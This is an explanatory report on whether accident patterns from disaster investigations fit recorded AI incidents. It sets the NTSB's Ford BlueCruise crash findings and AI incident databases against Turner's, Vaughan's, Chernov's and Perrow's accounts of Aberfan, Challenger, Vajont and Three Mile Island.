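# Do the Accident Patterns Found in Disaster Investigations Fit Recorded AI Incidents?

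## What is being compared with what?

Accident investigators reconstruct how a disaster happened so as to prevent the next one. They, and the sociologists and engineers who study their reports, have described sequences of events that seem to recur before disasters with little else in common, such as the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Public databases of harm involving artificial intelligence (AI) are much newer. They cover car crashes, wrongful arrests, scams and data leaks, mostly in a few lines each. This report asks whether the same sequences appear in these databases, and whether anyone could use them to foresee a serious AI failure.

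### One crash, two accounts

In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es hit stationary vehicles on American highways at night, killing three people. Both drivers were using BlueCruise, a Ford system that steers and controls speed on certain highways. Drivers can take their hands off the wheel but must still watch the road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, spent two years on the crashes. The crashes also have an entry in the incident monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly rich countries.

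The OECD's *NTSB Investigates Fatal Ford BlueCruise AI Crashes* (2026), the database version, is short. According to its three-sentence, AI-generated summary, there were two fatal crashes, in San Antonio and Philadelphia, the cars were in partial automation mode and failed to detect stationary vehicles, and US safety agencies are investigating system limitations and driver distraction. The entry lists the harm as "Physical (death)", the people affected as "Consumers" and the industry as mobility. According to a note, the crashes count as an AI incident because the system neither braked nor steered and people died as a result.

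The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) examines the car's design. Ford had set the adaptive cruise control, the part of BlueCruise that manages speed, not to slow down for stationary vehicles when the car was traveling above 65 mph, even if the sensors had detected one. Hands-free driving was available up to 80 mph. Ford was worried about false alarms, because at long range the sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge abutment for a stopped car, and sudden braking for no reason is dangerous in fast traffic. The owner's manual warned that the cruise control was not a crash avoidance system, but it did not mention the 65 mph limit.

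That left two safeguards. One was automatic emergency braking, a separate function. Ford told the investigators that it would not expect the current generation of such systems to respond to a stationary car in conditions like these, at high speed and in the dark. The other was the driver, along with a camera that tracked his gaze. The camera system gave an alert after he had looked away continuously for five seconds, but a 0.2-second glance at the road restarted the count.

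On the evening of February 24, the San Antonio driver was following directions on the car's central screen to a charging station. In the last five seconds before the crash, he glanced at the road three times, for a total of at most 0.4 seconds. The monitoring software classified him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence, and gave no alert. The car was traveling at 74.7 mph and did not brake before it hit a Honda stopped in the center lane. The Honda's driver died.

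Ford did not know about the crash until March 8, when staff who monitor an online owners' forum read a post by the driver. The data Ford's cars send to the company do not include direct signs of a crash, such as an airbag going off. Ford heard about the Philadelphia crash, which happened on March 3, from the NTSB, according to Insurance Journal (2024).

The NTSB's finding of probable cause for San Antonio begins with the driver's distraction, which the agency attributed to overreliance on the automation. It listed two contributing factors: the system's inability to detect and respond to the Honda, and the Honda's position in the lane, which the Honda driver's heavy drinking may explain. The finding does not name the 65 mph rule. But readers of the full report can learn who chose the rule and why, and what Ford left out of the manual, so they can disagree with the NTSB about how much the rule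 mattered. The database entry lacks the detail needed to raise that question. Claims about slipping standards and lost warnings concern what people knew and decided over time, so they need a longer record like the full report.

### Templates, incidents and near misses

A *template* is an ordered set of stages, each with observable signs, that is supposed to recur before accidents of a certain kind. "Poor driver monitoring" is a common cause of crashes, but it is not a template because it has no sequence of stages. The stages need observable signs because a stage that nobody could observe would fit any accident.

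This report compares three accident patterns with recorded AI incidents. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the Challenger launch decision, used the term *normalization of deviance* for the process by which people come to accept a departure from a safety standard as normal because nothing bad has followed. This process doesn't require bad faith. In *warning suppression*, someone deliberately hides, blocks or overrules information they have about a danger. In a *cascading failure*, a failure in one part of a system causes failures in others, which can happen entirely among machines.

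For the events themselves the OECD has the most widely borrowed definitions, which Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, set out after a survey of more than 30 existing frameworks, standards and laws. An *AI incident* is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm:

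- injury or harm to people's health, which includes mental health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of the laws that protect fundamental, labor and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An *AI hazard* is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an AI incident. Both definitions include deliberate misuse and harm from training a model before its release. Perset and Aranda also define a serious AI incident, which covers any death, and an AI disaster, which disrupts a community or society so badly that it may not cope on its own. They add that smaller incidents can accumulate into a serious one.

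A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Moments before the San Antonio crash, another driver came upon the same Honda and swerved around it. If the Ford's driver had looked up and swerved too, his drive would also have been a near miss, and quite possibly nobody would have recorded it.

Sources disagree on how to classify near misses. The OECD definitions treat them as hazards. The AI Incident Database, a public archive run by a nonprofit, counts some near misses as incidents. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) gives the example of a robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power. The database includes this as a "near harm", but it usually excludes a case where the robot senses its own abnormal movement and shuts down, because the safeguard worked. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms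 from General-Purpose AI* (2025) also counts near misses as incidents, and notes that no consensus definition existed as of July 2025. The word "incident" may therefore cover different events in different databases. The OECD's usage is more useful for a question about early stages, because it separates events that caused harm from events that only might have.

A *precursor* is an earlier event that contains part of the sequence leading to a later accident. It may be a near miss or an accident itself. The San Antonio crash looks like a precursor of the Philadelphia crash eight days later. Both involved the same model of car in the same hands-free mode, at night, at over 70 mph, with a stationary vehicle ahead and a driver who had stopped paying attention. This is an interpretation, and the NTSB does not use the word for these crashes. The Philadelphia driver was also impaired by alcohol and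 doing 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone. Whether an event is a precursor depends on what happens afterwards, so San Antonio could not have been labelled one before the Philadelphia crash.

### What an investigation is, and what a database is

*Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) describes an accident investigation as an effort to find out what happened, why it happened, and what to change so that it does not happen again. The evidence ranges from flight recorders to company policies and long interviews with the people involved, such as a pilot or a maintenance engineer. Investigators typically keep this work separate from any inquiry into blame or liability, partly so that staff will speak openly. National agencies also have legal powers. US law allows the NTSB to subpoena witnesses and records. In the BlueCruise cases, its staff removed computer modules from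 the cars, had Ford decrypt the contents, questioned Ford representatives about the braking system and obtained drivers' phone records. Investigations take time. The safety researcher Philip Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expects a preliminary report within 30 days and a final one after 12 to 24 months, and the BlueCruise report took 25 months. Investigators also don't always get all the evidence. The San Antonio driver gave interviews to the police and to Ford but not to the NTSB, and the module that should have logged what each sensor detected had saved nothing about the crash, perhaps because the impact cut its power.

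AI incident databases are catalogs compiled mostly from news reports. The AI Incident Database has human editors, who record publicly documented allegations without ruling on whether each one is true. It held over 750 incidents, drawn from more than 3,000 outside reports, when *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) appeared, and more than 1,200 incidents by the time of VCU's *the ai incident database* (2025), a university blog post. The editors aim for a description of about 500 characters and prefer to start from an official document, but often there is little besides news coverage. Even for a crash that the NTSB investigated, a fatal Tesla collision in Mountain View, California, in 2018, 13 of the 14 reports attached to the database's *Incident 321* come from news outlets and one from the NTSB. The OECD's monitor uses only news and is largely automated.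 According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, language models sort news events into incidents, hazards and everything else, and another model writes the summary from the top three articles. The OECD does not independently verify the results and expects them to cover only a subset of what happens.

### Why make the comparison

If serious failures pass through recognizable early stages, someone who knows those stages might catch the next failure while it is still a series of small irregularities. Transport has long worked on a similar principle, and the AI Incident Database's *About* page names the records of US aviation and road safety agencies as the database's models. The database is meant to let developers look up past failures and avoid repeating them.

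Some evidence suggests that AI failures repeat. *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, the NTSB's summary of its work on vehicle automation, lists recurring issues, including drivers who disengage from the road for long periods and weak methods of checking that they are paying attention. The Mountain View Tesla crash fits that list, as does the San Antonio crash six years later. A carmaker can use these recurring causes to decide what to fix, but they fall short of a template because they do not show that the trouble develops in a particular order, or that anyone at the company could have recognized an early stage before the crash.

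So far, writers on AI have mostly applied ideas from accident research by analogy. Winfield and colleagues demonstrate their proposed method on an invented accident, in which a care robot fails to call for help when an elderly woman collapses. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapt the "chain of causes" of human-factors research, which in aviation leads from organizational practices down to an individual's mistake. Their chain for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by taking actions with tools, runs from choices in training and design, through the circumstances of use, to errors in how the agent handles the task. They illustrate it with real episodes and offer it as a way to generate hypotheses about a given incident, but they do not count how often each chain occurs. They also point out that existing AI incident databases do not systematically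 record the information needed to find causes.

An analogy can be a good source of ideas and still be poor evidence, because the person drawing it picks the case. Anyone with Challenger in mind can find an AI failure that resembles it. To learn how common the resemblance is, a researcher would have to go through a whole collection of incidents, including the dull ones, and record whether each stage of the template was present, absent or impossible to determine. No published study appears to have done this with any of the three templates. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI Incident Database hosts several simpler classification schemes, but that nobody has applied even one of them to all of its records. It also finds no widely adopted system for collecting near misses involving AI, where early stages should be easiest to find.

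The existing schemes would not settle the matter anyway, because some sort incidents by type of harm and others by technical cause. For the Mountain View crash, the causal labels in the AI Incident Database list the AI as the responsible entity, the outcome as unintentional and the timing as after deployment. The NTSB also found that the driver's injuries were worse because the crash barrier the Tesla hit had been wrecked in an earlier collision and not repaired. The California Highway Patrol had not reported the damage, and the state transportation department had systemic problems making such repairs on time.

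## How do safety standards slip and warnings get lost before a disaster?

The British sociologist Barry Turner built his theory of disasters around conditions that exist for some time before an accident and that somebody could have acted on, like the unrepaired barrier at Mountain View. *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* (Turner, 1976) compared the public inquiries into three disasters: the slide of a coal-waste tip onto the Welsh village of Aberfan, a collision between an express train and a road transporter at Hixon in England, and a fire at the Summerland leisure center on the Isle of Man. The common features he found included organizations' rigid beliefs about where danger lay, a more visible problem (he called it a decoy) that drew attention away from the real one, and officials who brushed aside complaints from outsiders.

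### Turner's six stages

From these cases Turner drew a sequence of six stages, which he developed in his book *Man-Made Disasters* (1978):

1. *Notionally normal starting point.* People share beliefs about the hazards around them, and follow laws, codes and customs that fit those beliefs. The beliefs may already be wrong.
2. *Incubation period.* Events that conflict with the beliefs pile up, and people miss them or misread them.
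3. *Precipitating event.* Something happens that nobody can ignore, and it changes how people see the earlier events.
4. *Onset.* The precautions collapse and the harm follows.
5. *Rescue and salvage.* People at the scene drop enough of their old assumptions to cope with the emergency.
6. *Full cultural readjustment.* An inquiry works out what happened, and people revise their beliefs and their rules.

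Aberfan went through all six stages. Britain's National Coal Board, which ran the mines, concentrated on dangers underground and gave almost no attention to its waste tips. In 1958 its workers started a new tip over a spring on the mountainside above the village. Part of the tip slipped in 1963, and that year the local council wrote to the Board about the danger to the school below. On October 21, 1966, the tip gave way and buried the school and nearby houses, killing 144 people, 116 of them children. Villagers and miners dug for survivors. A tribunal blamed ignorance, ineptitude and poor communication rather than wickedness, and in 1969 Parliament passed a law on the safety of tips. Aberfan can't be used to test Turner's theory, because it is one of the cases he built the theory from.

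Turner was most interested in the second stage, the incubation period, and his book sorts its events by why nobody acted on them. Some go unnoticed because people start from a wrong assumption, such as the belief that tips are harmless. In complicated situations, several people may each hold some of the relevant facts but never put them together. Staff may also see a safety rule being broken and do nothing because the rule looks out of date. Sometimes people see a danger growing but play it down because they are reluctant to believe the worst. Choo (2008), in *Organizational Disasters*, later made a similar list of "information impairments" that lead organizations to disregard warning signals, beginning with blind spots in what they know.

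To apply Turner's stages to a case, a coder needs a dated event that came before the trigger and conflicted with what people believed about the hazard, and evidence that people at the time missed or misread it. A change of rules after the accident marks the sixth stage. The third, fourth and fifth stages occur in almost any accident serious enough to need a rescue, so finding them is weak evidence that a case fits Turner's model.

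### Five steps to a launch

Turner's incubation period lasts years, during which people attend meetings and sign forms. Diane Vaughan reconstructed that paperwork for the Challenger disaster in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996).

The shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters came in segments, and two rubber O-rings, a primary and a secondary that served as backup, sealed each joint. A contractor, Morton Thiokol, built the boosters under the supervision of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. Hot gas was never supposed to damage the rings, so any erosion was a departure from the design.

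The presidential commission that investigated the accident traced the trouble to 1977, when a test showed that pressure opened the joint slightly instead of tightening it. Engineers at Marshall called the design unacceptable. Thiokol expected it to work, and the two organizations settled for modifications. After the second shuttle flight, launched on November 12, 1981, engineers found a primary ring eroded to a depth of 0.053 inches. They blamed the putty that shielded the ring from hot gas and changed the way workers applied it, and the next flight had no erosion. In December 1982 NASA put the joint in its most serious category, Criticality 1, because it could no longer count on the backup ring. A waiver signed in March 1983 allowed flights to continue.

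Vaughan's book describes a sequence of five steps that engineers and managers repeated whenever the rings gave trouble. The commission's record of one flight, 41-B, shows all of them:

1. *Signal of potential danger.* After the launch on February 3, 1984, engineers took the recovered boosters apart and found erosion on primary rings in two joints.
2. *Official acknowledgment.* Marshall entered the erosion in its system for tracking problems.
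3. *Review of the evidence.* An analysis put the deepest possible erosion at 0.090 inches. In a laboratory test, a ring with 0.095 inches cut away had still held, at about three times the pressure inside a booster.
4. *Official acceptance of the risk.* The entry in the tracking system concluded that erosion might happen again and was no reason to hold up a launch.
5. *Launch.* The next flight, 41-C, lifted off on April 6, 1984. It also came back with an eroded ring.

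The design called for rings that gas did not damage, but the reviewers were now asking whether the damage stayed within a depth they could tolerate. Everyone followed procedure, and the analysis was not careless. Once the reviewers had accepted a depth, it became the standard for the next review, so the limit could move a long way without anyone deciding to move it.

The standard slipped further in 1985. On 51-C, launched on January 24 after unusually cold nights, hot gas blew past the primary rings in two joints. Thiokol concluded that the cold had made this more likely and that it might happen again on the next flight, but judged the condition acceptable. On 51-B, launched on April 29, gas burned through a primary ring in a nozzle joint and damaged the backup. Marshall then imposed a launch constraint, which is meant to stop flights until a problem is dealt with, but waived it for six flights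 in a row. By the end of the year Thiokol was suggesting that NASA treat the matter as closed, although erosion had appeared on 14 of 24 missions (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023, *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance*).

In *System Effects*, Vaughan looks back at both shuttle disasters and explains why such signals did not alarm the people who saw them. Some signals were mixed. A flight with damage came before one with little or none, so engineers believed they had fixed the problem. Other signals were weak because the circumstances seemed too unusual to recur, as a freak cold spell in Florida could seem. By the end, damage was so frequent that it was routine, and engineers took the pattern as a sign that the machine was working as predicted.

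On the evening of January 27, 1986, with temperatures below freezing forecast for the morning, Thiokol's engineers argued by teleconference against launching. They wanted to wait for at least 53°F, the temperature of the coldest flight so far. They had too few tests to show how the rings would behave below that temperature, and NASA's managers did not accept the lack of data as a reason to delay. Thiokol's managers conferred in private and reversed the company's advice. In their written approval, they noted that the rings could lose three times as much material as on 51-C and still seal. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, objected to this kind of reasoning. He wrote that the rings were not designed to erode, so the erosion was a clue that something was wrong and could not serve as a safety margin. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, and all seven astronauts died.

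### Why nobody stopped it

Vaughan's explanation starts with *production pressure*, the demand for output that competes with caution. NASA needed to keep to its schedule to secure its yearly funding from Congress. It still halted flights when it saw a clear threat, such as a cracked fuel duct in the main engine. The pressure caused harm when a problem was ambiguous and the shuttle seemed to be tolerating it, because NASA had neither the time nor the money to study such problems thoroughly. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as a reversed burden of proof. Engineers once had to show that a launch was safe, but by 1986 those who wanted to wait had to show that it was unsafe. Because nearly every organization has deadlines, a tight deadline alone is poor evidence of this mechanism. The evidence also has to show that the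 deadline changed how people handled a particular doubt.

*False assurance from past success* means treating the absence of disaster as evidence of safety. Each safe shuttle flight seemed to confirm that the previous review had been right, though a couple of dozen flights could prove little. False assurance can also lead people to report fewer problems. Sedlar and colleagues cite an analysis of shuttle missions by Dillon and others, which found that reports of anomalies fell as missions accumulated before each of the two shuttle disasters. The analysts suspected that people had stopped reporting familiar problems rather than solved them. Insulating foam had come off the fuel tank on at least 30 missions before a piece of it fatally damaged the shuttle Columbia in 2003. Only months before that accident, NASA had downgraded the foam loss from an "in-flight anomaly" to an "action item".

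Vaughan uses the term *structural secrecy* for the way an organization's structure, and its members' dependence on one another for information, hide the seriousness of a problem from those who oversee it. This can happen without anyone keeping a secret. Before each launch, NASA held a four-level Flight Readiness Review that was open and deliberately adversarial. But the upper levels depended on the project engineers for their evidence, so they received conclusions without some of the reasons behind them. After the 51-C damage, for example, Thiokol's presentation to Marshall discussed the cold, but the single entry that reached NASA headquarters in February 1985 did not mention temperature. It called the risk acceptable because the exposure was limited and there was a backup ring.

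NASA's internal safety organization depended on NASA for its money and authority, had lost staff to budget cuts, and could not run its own tests. An outside safety panel was independent but visited infrequently. According to Vaughan, everyone at NASA knew about the erosion, and the problem was how they defined the risk.

In 2003, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found much the same causes as Vaughan had found for Challenger. This is weaker confirmation than an independent finding would be, because Vaughan worked on the board's staff and the board used her earlier research for the comparison. But the board also had its own evidence, and the parallel between Columbia's foam strikes and Challenger's O-ring damage is clear.

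### Did the managers gamble?

According to a summary on the website Psych Safety, Vaughan found that the people who launched Challenger made a mistake while following the rules, and did not knowingly gamble with lives. Following every rule even made things worse, because it convinced them that they had done all they could for safety. Vaughan rejected the usual earlier account, in which managers under schedule and budget pressure knowingly overrode the engineers. Sociologists call the figure in such accounts the "amoral calculator", a person who weighs what they could lose by breaking a safety rule against what they could gain, then breaks it.

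Much of the record supports her. Managers wrote down their reasons for accepting the erosion and presented the erosion at formal reviews, which suggests they weren't trying to conceal a gamble. Sedlar and colleagues quote one of the managers responsible for the boosters, who said afterwards that erosion was "accepted and indeed expected" and so no longer counted as an anomaly to resolve before the next flight.

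But some evidence counts against this explanation. In July 1985 the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned his superiors in writing that the joint could cause loss of life. On the evening before the launch, engineers who knew the joint well advised against launching, and managers with an interest in going ahead overruled them. The commission also criticized Marshall's managers for trying to solve serious problems internally instead of reporting them to their superiors, and found that Challenger's last flight went ahead with no record of a waiver. Charles Perrow, another sociologist of accidents, later complained that Vaughan had attributed to culture what she should have attributed to power.

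Vaughan's account explains the years from 1981 to 1985 better, since it would be strange for so many people to gamble so openly for so long. It is harder to tell which account fits the teleconference, because a manager who sincerely believed the rings were safe might have said exactly the same things as one who wanted the launch badly enough to stop asking whether they were.

### Does the pattern hold outside NASA?

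Writers have since applied the idea of normalization of deviance to hospitals, oil rigs, railways and chemical plants. Sedlar and colleagues searched four databases in February 2021 and found 147 papers, of which 33 met their criteria. They left out papers that discussed only the shuttle disasters. From the 33 papers they drew seven components of normalization of deviance: normalization of risk, production pressure, design of procedures and workplaces, leadership, culture, lack of negative consequences, and response to early signs of trouble. In their framework, these components form a loop. Someone departs from a procedure, nothing bad follows, nobody steps in, and the next departure starts from the new practice. This repeats until a loss interrupts it.

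Safety standards also slip in routine work. Clinicians disconnect a patient's monitors before the patient has fully woken from anesthesia so they can free the operating room sooner. Some train drivers make whole journeys under caution signals and stop treating them as warnings. New safeguards can make the problem worse because people who feel protected may take more shortcuts.

These examples also broaden the concept. At NASA, the hardware departed from its design while people followed their procedures, whereas the clinicians and many of the other workers in the review depart from the procedures themselves. Both fit the concept if the departure comes to seem normal, but a decision like NASA's produces waivers and minutes, while a shortcut on a ward may leave no record until somebody gets hurt.

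Barkett and colleagues cite the review by Sedlar and colleagues as consistent evidence of the same dynamics in every sector examined. The review is too weak to support that claim, because it found papers by searching for terms such as "normalization of deviance" and "risk normalization", and so selected authors who already thought the idea applied. Agreement among those authors shows that the concept can be applied in many sectors, but it is little evidence of how often drift happens. The components also appeared unevenly. Production pressure came up in 11 of 14 healthcare papers, but the normalization of risk came up in only 3 of them, compared with 8 of 9 papers on energy and process industries.

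Most of the papers were conceptual or relied on secondary data such as accident reports, and one person did all the coding. Sedlar and colleagues call their framework preliminary and untested. A stronger study would also have to examine organizations where standards slipped without an accident following, and accidents with no drift before them. Without these comparisons, nobody can tell whether drift raises the risk of disaster, or by how much.

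For an individual case, however, Vaughan's sequence does yield things to look for. The following signs are derived from it, and are not a published coding scheme:

- *A prior standard.* A rule, design limit or stated expectation existed before anyone departed from it.
- *Repetition.* The departure happened on at least two dates, with no serious harm in between.
- *Knowledge.* The people responsible knew about it at the time.
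- *Acceptance.* They treated it as tolerable, for instance by granting a waiver, closing a report or lowering a severity rating.
- *A moving baseline.* A later decision relied on the earlier acceptance or on the lack of harm, or allowed a larger departure.

The last sign separates drift from a single bad decision, and it is probably the hardest to find in a short record. If nobody knew about the departure from the standard, nobody normalized it, though the case may fit Turner's incubation period. Production pressure and structural secrecy help explain drift, but either can occur without it, so a coder should record them separately from drift.

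### When someone hides the warning

At Vajont, in the Italian Alps, people misjudged a danger and also failed to pass on warnings about it. A private electricity company, SADE, was building what was then the world's highest arch dam. In 1959, after a landslide at another of its reservoirs, SADE had geologists examine the slopes at Vajont. They reported that more than 200 million cubic meters of rock might come down. The dam's architect and chief engineer asked them to moderate some of their conclusions and proposed more studies, which predicted only a small slide. The inspectors responsible for the dam never received the geologists' warnings or the results of tests on a model reservoir. In October 1963, 260 million cubic meters of rock fell into the water, sending a wave over the dam that killed at least 1,921 people.

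This account comes from Dmitry Chernov, who had advised Russian companies on crisis communication, and Didier Sornette, a professor of entrepreneurial risks at ETH Zurich. Their book *Man-Made Catastrophes and Risk Information Concealment* (2016) covers 25 disasters in detail and 20 more briefly, including Bhopal, Chernobyl, the collapse of Enron and the Fukushima nuclear accident. The book also forms the main part of Chernov's 2015 thesis, *Causes of Failures in Intra- and Inter-organizational Risk Information Transmission*.

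They identify about 30 causes of concealment, and the motives among them are mostly ordinary. Employees want to look good to their superiors and fear that admitting a mistake will make them seem incompetent. They also tend to withhold bad news from managers who welcome only good news. Companies protect short-term profits, and officials worry about causing panic or exposing national secrets. After a serious failure, people may fear prosecution. Those who do speak up often lose their careers. At Vajont, according to Chernov, managers were concerned about the dam's prestige and the company's share price, and later about the consequences of being honest while the company was being nationalized.

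Chernov describes three ways that warnings get lost. Subordinates send reassuring reports upward, managers ignore warnings from workers or researchers, or executives hide a known defect from the people who operate the equipment, as the developers of the Chernobyl reactor did. The third is easy to overlook if suppression is understood only as keeping bad news from managers.

Chernov and Sornette use "concealment" in two senses. One is deliberate hiding or misrepresentation. The other is any situation in which facts do not reach the people who should use them, including through complexity or miscommunication, so it also covers structural secrecy. Their list of causes is just as broad, and includes long chains of communication and "habituation" (the loss of alertness after years without accidents) as well as fear and self-interest. They count Challenger among their cases and connect it with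 rushed work, slow channels to executives and a lack of incentives for whistleblowers, none of which establishes that someone hid anything. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) also blurs the distinction, listing "poor risk perception or active concealment of risk" as a single precondition of disaster.

The two problems have different remedies. Clearer reporting lines may help when information gets lost on its way up, but they won't do much about a manager who edits the report.

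It can still be difficult to tell whether people hid a danger or stopped seeing it, as the accident at Russia's Sayano-Shushenskaya hydropower station shows. In August 2009 a turbine burst out of its housing and 75 workers died. Managers at the station had known about abnormal vibrations for months and had not warned headquarters. A similar accident had happened at another Soviet station in 1983, but the ministry had not spread the news widely, and engineers had come to regard small vibrations as normal. The managers may have kept quiet about a danger they recognized, or they may no longer have seen the vibrations as dangerous. Even at Vajont the two explanations are hard to separate, since SADE's own staff and their families had stayed in the nearby town of Longarone.

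How the cases were chosen limits what the study can show. Chernov and Sornette surveyed major disasters of the twentieth and early twenty-first centuries and picked those in which failures to pass on risk information had played a dominant role, so they were certain to find such failures in all of them. They acknowledge that they left out the many systems in which information flows well. A follow-up by Chernov, Sornette and colleagues (2022), *Causes of Failures in Intra-Organizational Risk Transmission*, has the same problem. It reports that one cause was present in 18 of 20 disasters, but without a comparable count for organizations that had no disaster, a manager cannot use that 90 percent to judge how worried to be. The cases do establish that deliberate suppression happens in many industries and under very different political systems.

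For warning suppression, a coder should look for these signs, which again are derived from the definitions and cases above:

- *A specific warning.* Someone identified the danger before the harm, and the record gives at least an approximate date.
- *A person who had it.* The record shows who wrote, received or controlled the information.
- *An act.* That person deleted, altered or withheld the warning, silenced or punished whoever gave it, or overruled it without answering it.
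- *Awareness.* Messages, testimony or the act itself suggest that the person understood what the warning was about.
- *A blocked recipient.* Someone who needed the information did not get it, or could not act on it.

A known motive makes a finding of suppression more convincing but is not required. Overruling needs particular caution. It is suppression if a manager brushes a warning aside to keep a date, but an error of judgment if the manager examines the warning, gives reasons and turns out to be wrong. Someone who believes that NASA's managers gambled would therefore code the teleconference of January 27 as suppression, while someone persuaded by Vaughan would not. If a record shows only that a warning existed and that no action followed, the right entry for the act is "cannot be determined".

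## How do small failures combine into a large one?

When standards drift or a manager suppresses a warning, people usually have months or years to step in. The operators on duty at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania had about two hours, and for most of that time they thought the reactor had too much water when it had too little. The sociologist Charles Perrow, who later complained that Vaughan had neglected power, wrote a paper on the accident soon afterwards. He usually explained what organizations do in terms of power, but in *Getting to Catastrophe* (2012) he recalls quickly deciding that this accident needed a different explanation, which he found in how the parts of the plant were connected.

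### Three Mile Island, minute by minute

The plant had two water circuits. Water in the primary circuit flowed through the reactor core under high pressure and carried heat to the steam generators. There the heat boiled water in the secondary circuit, and the steam drove a turbine. A tank called the pressurizer kept the primary circuit at the right pressure. At about 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, workers were clearing a clogged pipe on the secondary side.

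- *First seconds.* The pumps that fed the secondary circuit stopped, probably because water had leaked into an air line that controlled some valves. The turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically. Pressure in the primary circuit rose, and a relief valve at the top of the pressurizer opened to let steam out, as it should.
- *13 seconds.* The pressure had dropped enough for the valve to close, but it stuck open. In the control room, an indicator light told the operators that it had shut. Backup pumps for the steam generators had started, but someone had left the valves on their pipes closed, and nobody noticed for eight minutes.
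- *2 minutes.* With the pressure still falling, an emergency system began to pump water into the primary circuit.
- *About 4½ minutes.* The gauge on the pressurizer showed the water rising. The operators cut the emergency flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100, according to the President's Commission that investigated the accident.
- *74 to 101 minutes.* The main coolant pumps were shaking, and the operators turned them off. The top of the core was soon out of the water and overheating.
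- *2 hours 22 minutes.* Someone who had just arrived suspected the relief valve, and the operators closed a second valve behind it.

More than half of the core melted, but very little radiation escaped. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* estimates that the 2 million people nearby received an average extra dose of about a sixth of that from a chest X-ray.

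The operators' decision to cut the flow made sense if they didn't know the valve was stuck. The light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. No instrument measured the water over the core, because the reactor vessel was always full in normal operation and its designers had seen no need for one. The staff judged the level from the pressurizer instead. That worked until steam began to escape through the top of the pressurizer, and water rose there while the core was losing it. The operators had been trained never to let the pressurizer fill up, because they would then lose control of the pressure.

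### Why Perrow called such accidents normal

Perrow's encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* counts four failures at Three Mile Island. His book *Normal Accidents* (1984) lists them as stopped pumps, closed backup valves, a stuck relief valve and a misleading indicator light for that valve. Three of them had happened before, and the operators could easily have handled any one of the four alone. But the failures interacted in a way that nobody had foreseen.

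Perrow thought two properties made a system prone to small failures combining into a large one. *Interactive complexity* means that parts can affect each other in ways the designers did not plan and the operators cannot readily see. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another is complex. So is any system in which one component serves several functions or operators must infer what is happening from indirect readings. The parts of an assembly line interact in a simple sequence, which Perrow called linear. *Tight coupling* means that one step follows another so quickly or rigidly that there is little time or slack to intervene. The steps cannot wait or change order, and designers must build in any spare equipment beforehand. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since somebody can fill in for an absent teacher and a dean can reverse a bad decision.

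Perrow put the two properties on a chart:

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, most manufacturing, trade schools | Universities, research firms, welfare agencies |

He argued that systems in the top right corner will sooner or later have a *system accident*, in which small failures combine unexpectedly and spread before anyone understands them. He called these accidents "normal" because they are an inescapable property of the system, although they may be very rare. Adding safeguards does not solve the problem, since each one is another part that can fail and interact with the rest. In 1966, for example, a piece of zirconium broke off inside the Fermi reactor in Michigan, where engineers had added it for safety. It blocked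 the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

Perrow thought better management would not solve the problem either. A tightly coupled system needs central control because there is no time to debate, but a complex system needs people on the spot to use their own judgment, because only they can make sense of a strange combination of faults. An organization can hardly provide both. He concluded that society should redesign or scale back the most dangerous of these systems and abandon some of them.

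The theory covers fewer disasters than its fame suggests. Perrow said that Challenger, Bhopal and Chernobyl were not system accidents, because people had made large, avoidable mistakes, and he later excluded Fukushima for the same reason. In 2012 he defined a normal accident as one in which "everyone tries very hard to play safe". It's doubtful that Three Mile Island fits that definition, and Perrow wrote that the company did not appear to have tried very hard. Water had leaked into the same air line at least twice before. In September 1977, a relief valve had also stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, whose reactor came from the same manufacturer, and operators there had cut back the emergency water too. An engineer at the manufacturer wrote memos urging clearer instructions for operators, but no such instructions reached Three Mile Island before the accident. The years before the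 accident therefore also look like one of Turner's incubation periods, and a coder who found a cascade at Three Mile Island should still look for the other patterns.

Engineers have objected to Perrow's pessimism. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) accept his argument about backup equipment but point out that backup is the only engineering remedy he considers. Designers can also replace a hazardous material, simplify the system or separate its parts, and these measures need not add complexity. Perrow came close to agreeing in 2012, when he recommended building systems from modules so that a failure in one would not spread to the others.

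### Can a good organization avoid them?

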